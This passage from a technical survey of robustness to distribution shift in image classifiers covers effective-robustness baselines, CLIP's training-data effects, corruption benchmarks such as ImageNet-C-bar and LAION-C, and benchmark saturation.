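Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model in which such a line arises. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds of points, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The distribution shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves their centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction hardly ever lines up with what the classifier measures, so

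$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}).$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 90% standard accuracy has a shifted accuracy of about 82%. The result depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to the classifier. An adversarial attack breaks this condition because it tailors the shift to the model. Pretraining can also break it if the extra data contain information about the shift, and the model may then lie above the line.

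### Where the line fails

Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 gives a poor linear fit, with an r² of 0.44. The mathematical model suggests that this is because the noise changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. The noise varies equally in every direction, whereas natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, r² rose to 0.93. They also found that every corruption followed a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

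On Camelyon17, accuracy at the training hospitals predicts accuracy at the test hospital too poorly for a fitted line to serve as a baseline. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals range from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the test hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model doesn't remove the variation, although strong data augmentation reduces it. A line can still be fitted, but subtracting its prediction from a model's accuracy at the test hospital tells a reader very little.

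A model can also rise above the line for a useless reason. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of its predictions with random guesses has this effect. Take the invented fit from the discussion of the testbed, $\operatorname{logit}(\text{shifted}) = \operatorname{logit}(\text{standard}) - 0.6$, and a ten-class model that lies on it with 80% standard and 68.7% shifted accuracy. If the model guesses on one image in ten, its accuracies become

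$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 10 = 73.0\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 68.7 + 0.1 \times 10 = 62.8\%.$$

The fit predicts 59.7% at a standard accuracy of 73%, so effective robustness has risen from zero to 3.1 points even though the model has become worse on both test sets. Relative robustness is −5.9 points, which reflects the loss of accuracy under shift.

### CLIP and its training data

*Accuracy on the Line* reported that most training methods leave models on or near the line. CLIP did not fit this pattern. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested it zero-shot on the natural-shift suite and reported large effective robustness with ImageNet as the reference.

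Reruns by Feuer and colleagues include image-text models and ordinary networks with similar standard accuracy, so they show the size of the effect without a baseline fit. The last column gives average accuracy under natural shift as a share of standard accuracy.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Share kept under natural shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 76% | 94% |
| ResNet-34 | 73% | 42% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 60% | 71% |
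| AlexNet | 57% | 32% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50, 12 million images | 36% | 72% |
| ResNet trained on part of ImageNet | 37% | 27% |

CLIP ViT-L-14 therefore averages about 71% on the shifted images and ResNet-34 about 31%, a gap too large for standard accuracy to explain. The OpenCLIP result suggests that the effect does not require CLIP's 400 million training images, although the small OpenCLIP model is far less accurate overall. However, the advantage varies with the test set. Miller and colleagues found that two CLIP models were only slightly above the line on CIFAR-10.2.

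CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in its training images, its use of captions and its contrastive loss, which rewards the network for matching each image with its own text. Feuer and colleagues observed that every robust model in their collection used this kind of image-text training, along with a large dataset and a large network. But released models tend to combine these features, so a survey of them can't show which one matters.

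Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separately tested possible explanations for CLIP's large robustness gains. They ruled out training set size, language supervision and the contrastive loss. Robustness changed substantially when they swapped ImageNet images, with or without captions, for images from YFCC, a collection of photographs with text. They concluded that the training distribution matters most, and that captions help mainly by making large training sets easier to assemble.

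This is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of finished models. Even so, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question and notes that experiments on the role of training data had used low-accuracy models.

### Fitting on more than one reference test set

If training data explain CLIP's position above the line, the choice of ImageNet as the reference test set may contribute to it. ImageNet accuracy measures how well an ImageNet classifier handles its own training distribution, but CLIP was trained on a different one. Miller and colleagues had already found a related effect in ImageNet classifiers applied to CIFAR-10 without further training. These classifiers form their own line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets, because their training favours neither.

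Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that changing the reference test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models generally did better on ImageNetV2 when the two groups were compared at the same ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did better when they were compared at the same YFCC accuracy. In both cases, the group that had not trained on the reference data looked more robust. The reversal was less complete on ImageNet-R, where the two groups performed similarly at the same YFCC accuracy.

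Their correction fits shifted accuracy on both references at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets, the baseline becomes

$$\operatorname{logit}\big(\beta(x,y)\big) = w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b,$$

which is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus the prediction.

To illustrate the correction with an invented example, suppose model A trains on ImageNet and model B on LAION, a collection of web images with text. The fit with one reference is $\operatorname{logit}(\text{shifted}) = \operatorname{logit}(\text{reference}) - 0.82$, whichever reference it uses, and the plane has $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.4$.

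| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| LAION accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Shifted accuracy | 51% | 51% |
| Effective robustness, ImageNet reference | +0.3 points | +20.4 points |
| Effective robustness, LAION reference | +20.4 points | +0.3 points |
| Effective robustness, both references | +0.4 points | +0.4 points |

With ImageNet as the only reference, the fit predicts that model B will have 30.6% accuracy under distribution shift, so the model looks remarkably robust. Model A looks equally robust when LAION is the only reference. The plane fitted to both references predicts 50.6% for each model.

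YFCC and LAION have no ImageNet labels, so Shi and colleagues created some by searching the tags or captions for class names. They kept an image only if it matched exactly one class, and held out 50 images per class from training. The held-out sets contained 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408. They trained models on fractions of each dataset and on mixtures of two to get a wide range of accuracies.

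The next table gives average effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in percentage points.

| Training data | Models | ImageNet reference only | ImageNet and LAION references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 14 | +5.96 | −0.00 |
| Both | 56 | +3.32 | +0.16 |

With one reference, the ImageNet models average below zero because the baseline is fitted to all 107 models, whereas Taori and colleagues fit theirs only to standard ImageNet models. The LAION models' average advantage over the ImageNet models is therefore about 11 points, not 6. This advantage disappears when the second reference is added. In the YFCC comparison, adding a second reference lowers the YFCC models' average from 2.59 to 0.77 points.

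The method itself produces part of this result. The LAION models are used to fit the plane, and their high LAION accuracy sets them apart from the ImageNet models, so the fit can hide an advantage that all the LAION models share. In a fairer test, on models left out of the fit, the average effective robustness of OpenCLIP models trained on LAION falls from 22.6 points to 1.3. This supports the correction, but 7.5 points remain on ImageNet-R.

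Some fine-tuned models also keep an advantage. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and the advantage of its LAION versions is 4.7 points on average and 10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from this because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear.

Their method also requires known training data, so it cannot directly correct results for OpenAI's CLIP, whose training set is private. It also assumes that the two reference sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted set. That assumption is easier to accept for ImageNet and YFCC than for LAION, whose web images may include drawings and toys. If they do, controlling for LAION accuracy removes some of the ability that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test.

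Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to its training data, while Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no extra effective robustness. Both attribute the gain to the data, but they disagree about whether a gain from different data should count. Someone choosing a model to classify sketches would count it, while someone evaluating a training method would want to remove it, most simply by training the methods being compared on the same images.

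Shi and colleagues do not propose replacing the original measure when all the models share a training set. The two measures can rank such models differently. For LAION models on ImageNetV2, the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.49.

### Which models belong in the fit

A baseline fitted to several kinds of model together may fit none of them well. A single line that predicts ImageNet-R accuracy from ImageNet accuracy alone has an r² of 0.22 across the 107 ImageNet and LAION models. The LAION models average 9.5 points above the line and the ImageNet models 9.5 points below. Fitting the line to only the ImageNet models would give the same LAION models a much higher effective robustness.

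iWildCam poses a similar problem with less exotic models, because pretraining on ImageNet moves networks to a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with unfamiliar camera angles. Pretrained networks stay on the original line for FMoW, where every image looks straight down.

Miller and colleagues reply by limiting the claim. They conjecture that on shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, a fixed curve predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point for models that use ordinary training on the original training set. This leaves models with other training data out of the fit, so the baseline measures only how far a model departs from ordinary ImageNet training. The rule is reasonable as long as papers list the models they fitted.

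The effective robustness baseline doesn't help when shifted accuracy falls as standard accuracy rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in which the models with the best shifted accuracy had given up some standard accuracy. Suppose the baseline predicts 80% shifted accuracy for models with 90% standard accuracy, and 70% for models with 95%. If a model on the baseline goes from 90% to 95% standard accuracy and its shifted accuracy falls from 80% to 71%, it gains a point of effective robustness despite losing nine points of shifted accuracy, because the baseline predicts a ten-point drop.

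Teney and colleagues also warn that researchers who keep only the checkpoint with the best standard accuracy will miss the most robust models in these cases, and that their plots will never show the downward trend. DomainBed's results on Colored MNIST fit this description, since validation on the training domains failed to pick the IRM models that did best on the new colours.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to make standard and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. Their proof, for a linear classifier, gives conditions on the noise and nuisance features under which error on shifted data must be large. Shortcuts can have a similar effect by keeping a classifier from using the more complex features it should use.

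Without labelling the shifted images, researchers can check whether networks' accuracies on the original and shifted images follow a line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often two networks give the same answer. They found that agreement on the original and shifted images can follow a line too, and used it to test whether accuracy does. For shifts with labels, Shi and colleagues suggest the simpler safeguard of calculating effective robustness only if the baseline fits well enough.

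### When a good fit hides a shortcut

Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a benchmark on which the linear trend holds may fail to test whether models rely on spurious features, clues that predict the label in the training data but not in general. If a shift reversed such a clue, the models that used it most would tend to gain standard accuracy and lose shifted accuracy, which would weaken or reverse the upward trend. Requiring a minimum quality of fit could therefore exclude benchmarks that do test for spurious features.

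Colored MNIST can illustrate the argument. In its domains labelled +90% and +80%, colour points to the right label 90% and 80% of the time. In the −90% domain the relationship is reversed, so colour is right only 10% of the time. Imagine three classifiers that base some answers on colour and the rest on shape, and suppose that shape gives the right answer 70% of the time in every domain:

| Answers based on colour | +90% domain | +80% domain | −90% domain |
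|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Half | 80% | 75% | 40% |
| All | 90% | 80% | 10% |

With the +90% domain as the reference and the +80% domain as the test, the three classifiers lie exactly on an upward-sloping line, so none has any effective robustness, even though one ignores colour and another uses only colour. When the test domain is −90% instead, the line slopes downward and the difference between the classifiers becomes visible.

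*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that its baseline algorithms do well in the +90% and +80% domains but poorly in the −90% domain. Adding a +70% domain, where colour still predicts the label in the same direction, leaves a large difference between the worst and the median domain. Adding a −80% domain makes that difference much smaller. An average over domains can therefore look good or bad depending on how many of them reverse the shortcut.

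Benchmarks with a clear linear trend are still useful despite this objection. Shortcuts may still work under many practical shifts, such as a new year of satellite images, and developers still need to know how much accuracy falls under those shifts. But a high r² doesn't show that a robustness test is well designed. Camelyon17 has no precise linear trend, yet it may be better for detecting reliance on staining colours, and a rule that accepted only test sets with a close linear fit would exclude it.

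### Two meanings of effective robustness

Some papers use the same term for a different quantity. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, defines effective robustness as

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}},$$

the share of standard accuracy that survives the shift. Feuer and colleagues use the same ratio but call it simply robustness. Ponnock points out the clash with the older definition and recalculates the main results under both.

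The ratio doesn't control for standard accuracy in the same way. In the testbed example, the invented fit predicts 63.5% shifted accuracy for a model with 76% standard accuracy, and 75.7% for one with 85%. Two models with these scores have zero effective robustness by the original definition, but their ratios are 0.84 and 0.89, so the more accurate model appears more robust.

Ponnock's study compares two ways of using a pretrained transformer, called the teacher. One student network starts from the teacher's weights and fine-tunes them. The other starts from random weights and learns to copy the teacher's attention patterns. Both learn 100 of the ImageNet classes. The published ratios for ImageNetV2 are enough to calculate both definitions for a pair of students. A logit fit to the study's three fine-tuned networks and three networks trained without a teacher gives

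$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{shifted}) = 1.167\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{standard}) - 1.061.$$

| | Fine-tuned student | Attention-transfer student |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 89.2% | 82.5% |
| ImageNetV2 accuracy | 79.9% | 70.0% |
| Ratio | 0.896 | 0.849 |
| Accuracy predicted by the fit | 80.2% | 67.8% |
| Accuracy minus prediction | −0.3 points | +2.2 points |

The fine-tuned student is more robust by the ratio but less robust by the original definition. This calculation is only a demonstration, because ImageNetV2 has just 1,000 images of these classes and the attention-transfer student is less accurate than any network in the fit. Ponnock's own check, averaged over four natural test sets, shows the same disagreement. The table shows the fine-tuned student's lead in three training runs with different random seeds. The ratio and the other rows use different units, so only their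 signs are comparable.

| Definition | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | +0.0575 | +0.0323 | +0.0181 |
| Distance from a fit to all 24 models | −0.0181 | −0.0122 | +0.0525 |
| Distance from a fit to fine-tuned and untaught models | −0.0841 | −0.0464 | +0.0421 |
| Distance from a fit to those and the attention-transfer models | −0.0335 | −0.0255 | +0.0515 |

Changing the definition reverses the result for two of the three seeds. No signs change here when different models are used in the fit, but the difference for seed 0 changes in size by more than a factor of four. Ponnock ran this check after the main analysis and warns that 24 models with similar standard accuracy are too few for a reliable baseline.

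The definition also affects whether effective robustness appears to rise or fall with longer training. Across 15 attention-transfer runs, the ratio rises with training length (correlation 0.978), but effective robustness measured against a baseline fit falls (correlation between −0.56 and −0.85). Longer training raises shifted accuracy in these runs, but by less than the fit predicts from the rise in standard accuracy.

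When two models have equal standard accuracy, both definitions rank the one with higher shifted accuracy as more robust. Ponnock saved a checkpoint every five epochs (passes through the training data), so the two kinds of student could be compared at nearly the same standard accuracy. At about 88%, the highest standard accuracy that both reached, their ratios differed by at most half a percentage point, and the fine-tuned student had the higher ratio in two of the three pairs.

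## Whether the fixed test sets still measure distribution shift (2021–2026)

A fixed test set can stop measuring distribution shift because the shift also depends on the training data, which have changed since researchers released ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Some developers now alter their training images in ways that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Others train on hundreds of millions of web images, which include sketches, cartoons and blurry photographs. In both cases, a high score may only mean that the model was trained on images similar to those in the test set.

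### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

Augmentation means altering training images so that a network learns from more varied pictures. Researchers using ImageNet-C are asked not to train on its 15 corruptions, but this rule doesn't cover other alterations that look much the same. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested how much these similar alterations help. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and tested the networks on motion blur. Geometric augmentations helped a lot, but colour changes didn't help. The training method overlays altered copies of each image, so shifting the copies makes the result look blurred.

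To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues use the values $\hat f(x)$ that an ordinary network computes for an image $x$ in its last hidden layer. They describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to those values:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

An augmentation method can produce many transformations. The minimal sample distance is the distance between a corruption's average effect and the closest transformation in a sample $A$ from the method:

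$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

The formula uses the closest transformation because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

They then trained networks with each of the 512 combinations of nine simple image alterations. On 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors when their training images were closer to the test corruption. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies widely between ordinary photographs.

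### Smaller gains on ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentations help mainly because they resemble the test corruptions, they should help less with corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check this. They created 30 new corruptions and kept ten whose effects on a network's features were far from those of ImageNet-C. These include sparkles, checkerboard patterns and wave-like noise. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would make about as many errors as it does on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection before seeing any results for augmentation methods.

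The table gives ResNet-50's error rates in per cent and each method's gain over ordinary training in percentage points. All the corruptions were computed in memory.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
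| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, matches AugMix on ImageNet-C but loses most of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar, where it is 4.2 points worse than AugMix. AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter images in more varied ways, keep more than half of their gains. The figures for adversarial noise training and the two DeepAugment rows come from downloaded networks trained with different settings, so their gains over this baseline are approximate.

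The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, including a transformer and a network pretrained on a large set of loosely labelled photographs. The models' errors changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar.

The remaining gains depend on a few corruptions. Without blue-noise sampling and the checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue-noise sampling is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, so their distance measure may have failed to exclude a corruption that it should have, and the drop in gains could have been larger with a better selection.

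### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

Taori and colleagues had found that corruption scores are poor predictors of performance on some natural shifts, while Hendrycks and colleagues had found cases in which synthetic training helps. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the synthetic and natural changes look alike, but they did not test this on natural images. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) examined which selections of corruptions best predict natural robustness.

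They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how far training on one helps with the other. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be networks trained on corruptions 1 and 2, $m_0$ an ordinary network, and $R_j(m)$ the share of its standard accuracy that network $m$ keeps on corruption $j$. The overlap is

$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2(m_1)-R_2(m_0)}{R_2(m_2)-R_2(m_0)}+\frac{R_1(m_2)-R_1(m_0)}{R_1(m_1)-R_1(m_0)}\right)\right\}.$$

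Suppose training on defocus blur helps with motion blur 75% as much as training on motion blur itself does, and the reverse figure is 50%. The overlap is then the average, 0.625.

Laugros and colleagues used these scores to sort the corruptions into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is mixed. They then generated 1,000 random benchmarks for each design below and correlated 21 models' accuracy losses on each benchmark with the same models' losses on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

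| Number of corruptions | Selection | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | three from each of two categories | 0.668 |
| 6 | two from each of three categories | 0.694 |
| 6 | one from each of six categories | 0.716 |
| 12 | two from each of six categories | 0.740 |
| 18 | three from each of six categories | 0.748 |

Drawing corruptions evenly from the six categories also matters. When Laugros and colleagues kept 12 corruptions but drew them more and more unevenly, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. Seven of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noise or blur. Neither ImageNet-C nor its companion ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of slightly altered images, had an average correlation above 0.702. However, both predicted losses on ImageNetV2 better than the new selections did, and the researchers could not explain why.

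These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues use raw accuracy losses, which tend to be smaller for more accurate models on every test set. They say they checked that the models' standard accuracies were comparable, but the models range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 trained on additional data, so some of the correlation probably comes from differences in standard accuracy. The comparison between selections is more convincing than the individual correlations because the same models were used throughout.

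### CLIP without the images that resemble the tests

Models trained on web images may have seen close matches to the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a collection of web images, but only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model's accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no close match in its training data and up to 69% on sketches with duplicates there.

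Common kinds of sketch may be easier to classify, so the comparison doesn't prove that the matches caused the higher accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed similar images from LAION and retrained the model. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest image in ImageNet's training set. This left LAION no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

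They started from about 200 million LAION images without duplicates and added ImageNet's training images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 23.33 |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.78 | 69.35 | 22.70 |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.92 | 69.48 | 23.44 |
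| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.12 | 67.88 | 22.15 |

Removing the closest sketches from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, to 44.78%. That is still about 30 points higher than expected for an ImageNet-trained model with the same standard accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

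But this method removes a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembles a test image. Sketches of other animals remain, and a model can still learn from them how to recognise line drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole domain instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They set the classifiers' thresholds strictly enough for 98% precision and obtained two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. They also found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier pruning were renditions.

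They then trained CLIP models on training sets of equal size, with and without renditions. The percentages below are accuracies averaged over several ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. The cleaned versions leave out test images from the wrong domain.

| 57 million training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Natural tests, cleaned | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
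| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

CLIP trained on LAION-Natural, which leaves out both renditions and ambiguous images, is less than half as accurate on the cleaned rendition tests as CLIP trained on a random sample. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions restores the accuracy, which suggests that the missing ambiguous images did not cause the loss.

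*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* therefore challenges the 2023 conclusion. Close matches to individual test images contribute little, but other images in the same style contribute a lot. The largest training set in the new experiment had 57 million images, far fewer than OpenAI's 400 million. The relative loss was stable from 4 million images upwards, so a similar loss at larger scales is plausible but not established.

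However, on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which contain ordinary photographs, LAION-Natural models have about the same effective robustness as other LAION models, so renditions don't explain CLIP's advantage there. Unusual training photographs still might, but the domain of ImageNet-A is hard to define and filter out of the training data. The dispute over CLIP's reference test set raises the same question of whether such gains should count as robustness.

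### New distortions in LAION-C

Web photographs are often noisy, blurred or heavily compressed, so ImageNet-C has a similar problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found LAION images that resemble its corruptions. They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
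- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

LAION-C applies each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet validation images, which makes 131,040 test images. It groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people can take the same test. Nineteen students took it in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had two seconds to choose a class.

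The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five intensities. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

| Model or observer | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 Large | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 98.6 | 57.8 |
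| GPT-4o (2024) | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Best human | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average human | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

The best models beat the best human by about 12 points on average, but this lead comes from the checkerboard, shape and sticker distortions. On mosaics and glitched images, the best human scores higher than every model in the table. The human maximum also comes from a small group of students. Each student seems to have seen only two distortions, so the overall "best human" score must combine results from several people.

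High scores on LAION-C may not reflect recognition of the object. At the highest intensity, shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object on average. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise the scene from the remaining background, much as a classifier might recognise a cow from grass. This shortcut remains even though LAION-C is new to the models.

Li and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that LAION-C is a larger shift than ImageNet-C. The first, the difficulty of its images, is weaker because they set the highest intensities so that either people or a standard transformer would do no better than guessing. The second is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections in a network's feature space. The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This measure does not rely on accuracy, but it depends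 on the network that supplies the features, here a CLIP model.

LAION-C could become outdated in the same way as its predecessor. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on images with the six distortions to show that the task is solvable. The model's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. They ask other researchers not to train on the distortions except for analysis.

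### Room for improvement and label errors

Li and colleagues describe ImageNet-C as saturated, meaning that scores no longer distinguish between good models. Their clearest evidence is that accuracy levels off on a 16-class version. The full 1,000-class version leaves more room for improvement. Its highest score in the Papers With Code 2 index is 73.6%, from a model published in April 2022.

ImageNet-A has much less room for improvement. An average of several fine-tuned BASIC models leads the archived ranking, whose newest paper dates from January 2024, with 94.17%. The dataset's creators estimated that people would score roughly 90%. For ImageNet-R, the 2023 study of CLIP's training data reports 73.48% for a fairly small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, which is only a lower bound on what larger models can do. None of these figures is a 2026 record, and the RobustBench and timm tables are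 also out of date.

Wrong labels limit measured accuracy, because a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled image is marked wrong. They can't be the main obstacle on ImageNet-C, which uses the labels of the ImageNet validation set. EVA-02 Large matches 90.05% of those labels on the unaltered photographs, so wrong labels can account for at most about 10 percentage points of the 26.4% that the 73.6% model misses. Severe fog or blur may also limit accuracy by hiding some objects completely.

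Label errors could matter more on ImageNet-A. An accuracy of 94.17% leaves about 437 mistakes among 7,500 images. If 2% of the labels were wrong, they could account for 150 of these mistakes, or about a third. The 2% figure is only an illustration, and people would have to recheck the labels to find the actual error rate.

ImageNet-R has a different labelling problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 5% of its images belong to the wrong domain. For example, a photograph of a strawberry may have the right class label, but it doesn't test whether a model recognises drawings of strawberries. Such images can raise the scores of models that handle only photographs. On the cleaned rendition tests, the model trained on LAION-Natural loses 4.2 points, while the model trained on a random sample loses 1.1.

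Standard accuracy can also saturate. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a family of image networks trained without labels, reports 99.6% on ordinary CIFAR-10 for its largest model and 99.5% for a competitor. The difference is only ten images, but on the logit scale used for baseline fits it is as large as the difference between 50% and 55.6%. A few mislabelled test images could therefore noticeably change the shifted accuracy that a baseline fit predicts for such models.

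### Repeated tuning and the case for frozen images

Researchers can also fit a test set by trying many methods and publishing those that score well. Recht and colleagues found little sign of this on the ImageNet validation set, but the evidence for the shifted test sets is less direct. The RobustBench maintainers gave possible overfitting to ImageNet-C as a reason for adding ImageNet-3DCC, but did not measure it. Repeated tuning could explain the smaller gains on ImageNet-C-bar, but so could an augmentation that resembles ImageNet-C by chance.

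Mintun and colleagues argue that the risk is high because ImageNet-C has so few types of corruption. A researcher who develops an augmentation method is in effect testing it on 15 examples, however many photographs each corruption is applied to. They recommend tuning on one set of corruptions and testing on a dissimilar set. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are too similar to the 15 test corruptions to serve this purpose. The concern still applies, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

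Scores on a replaced or cleaned test set can't be compared directly with scores on the original. The model trained on a random LAION sample leads the LAION-Natural model by 18.7 points on the original rendition tests and by 21.8 on the cleaned ones. Scores on the saved and in-memory versions of ImageNet-C aren't directly comparable either.

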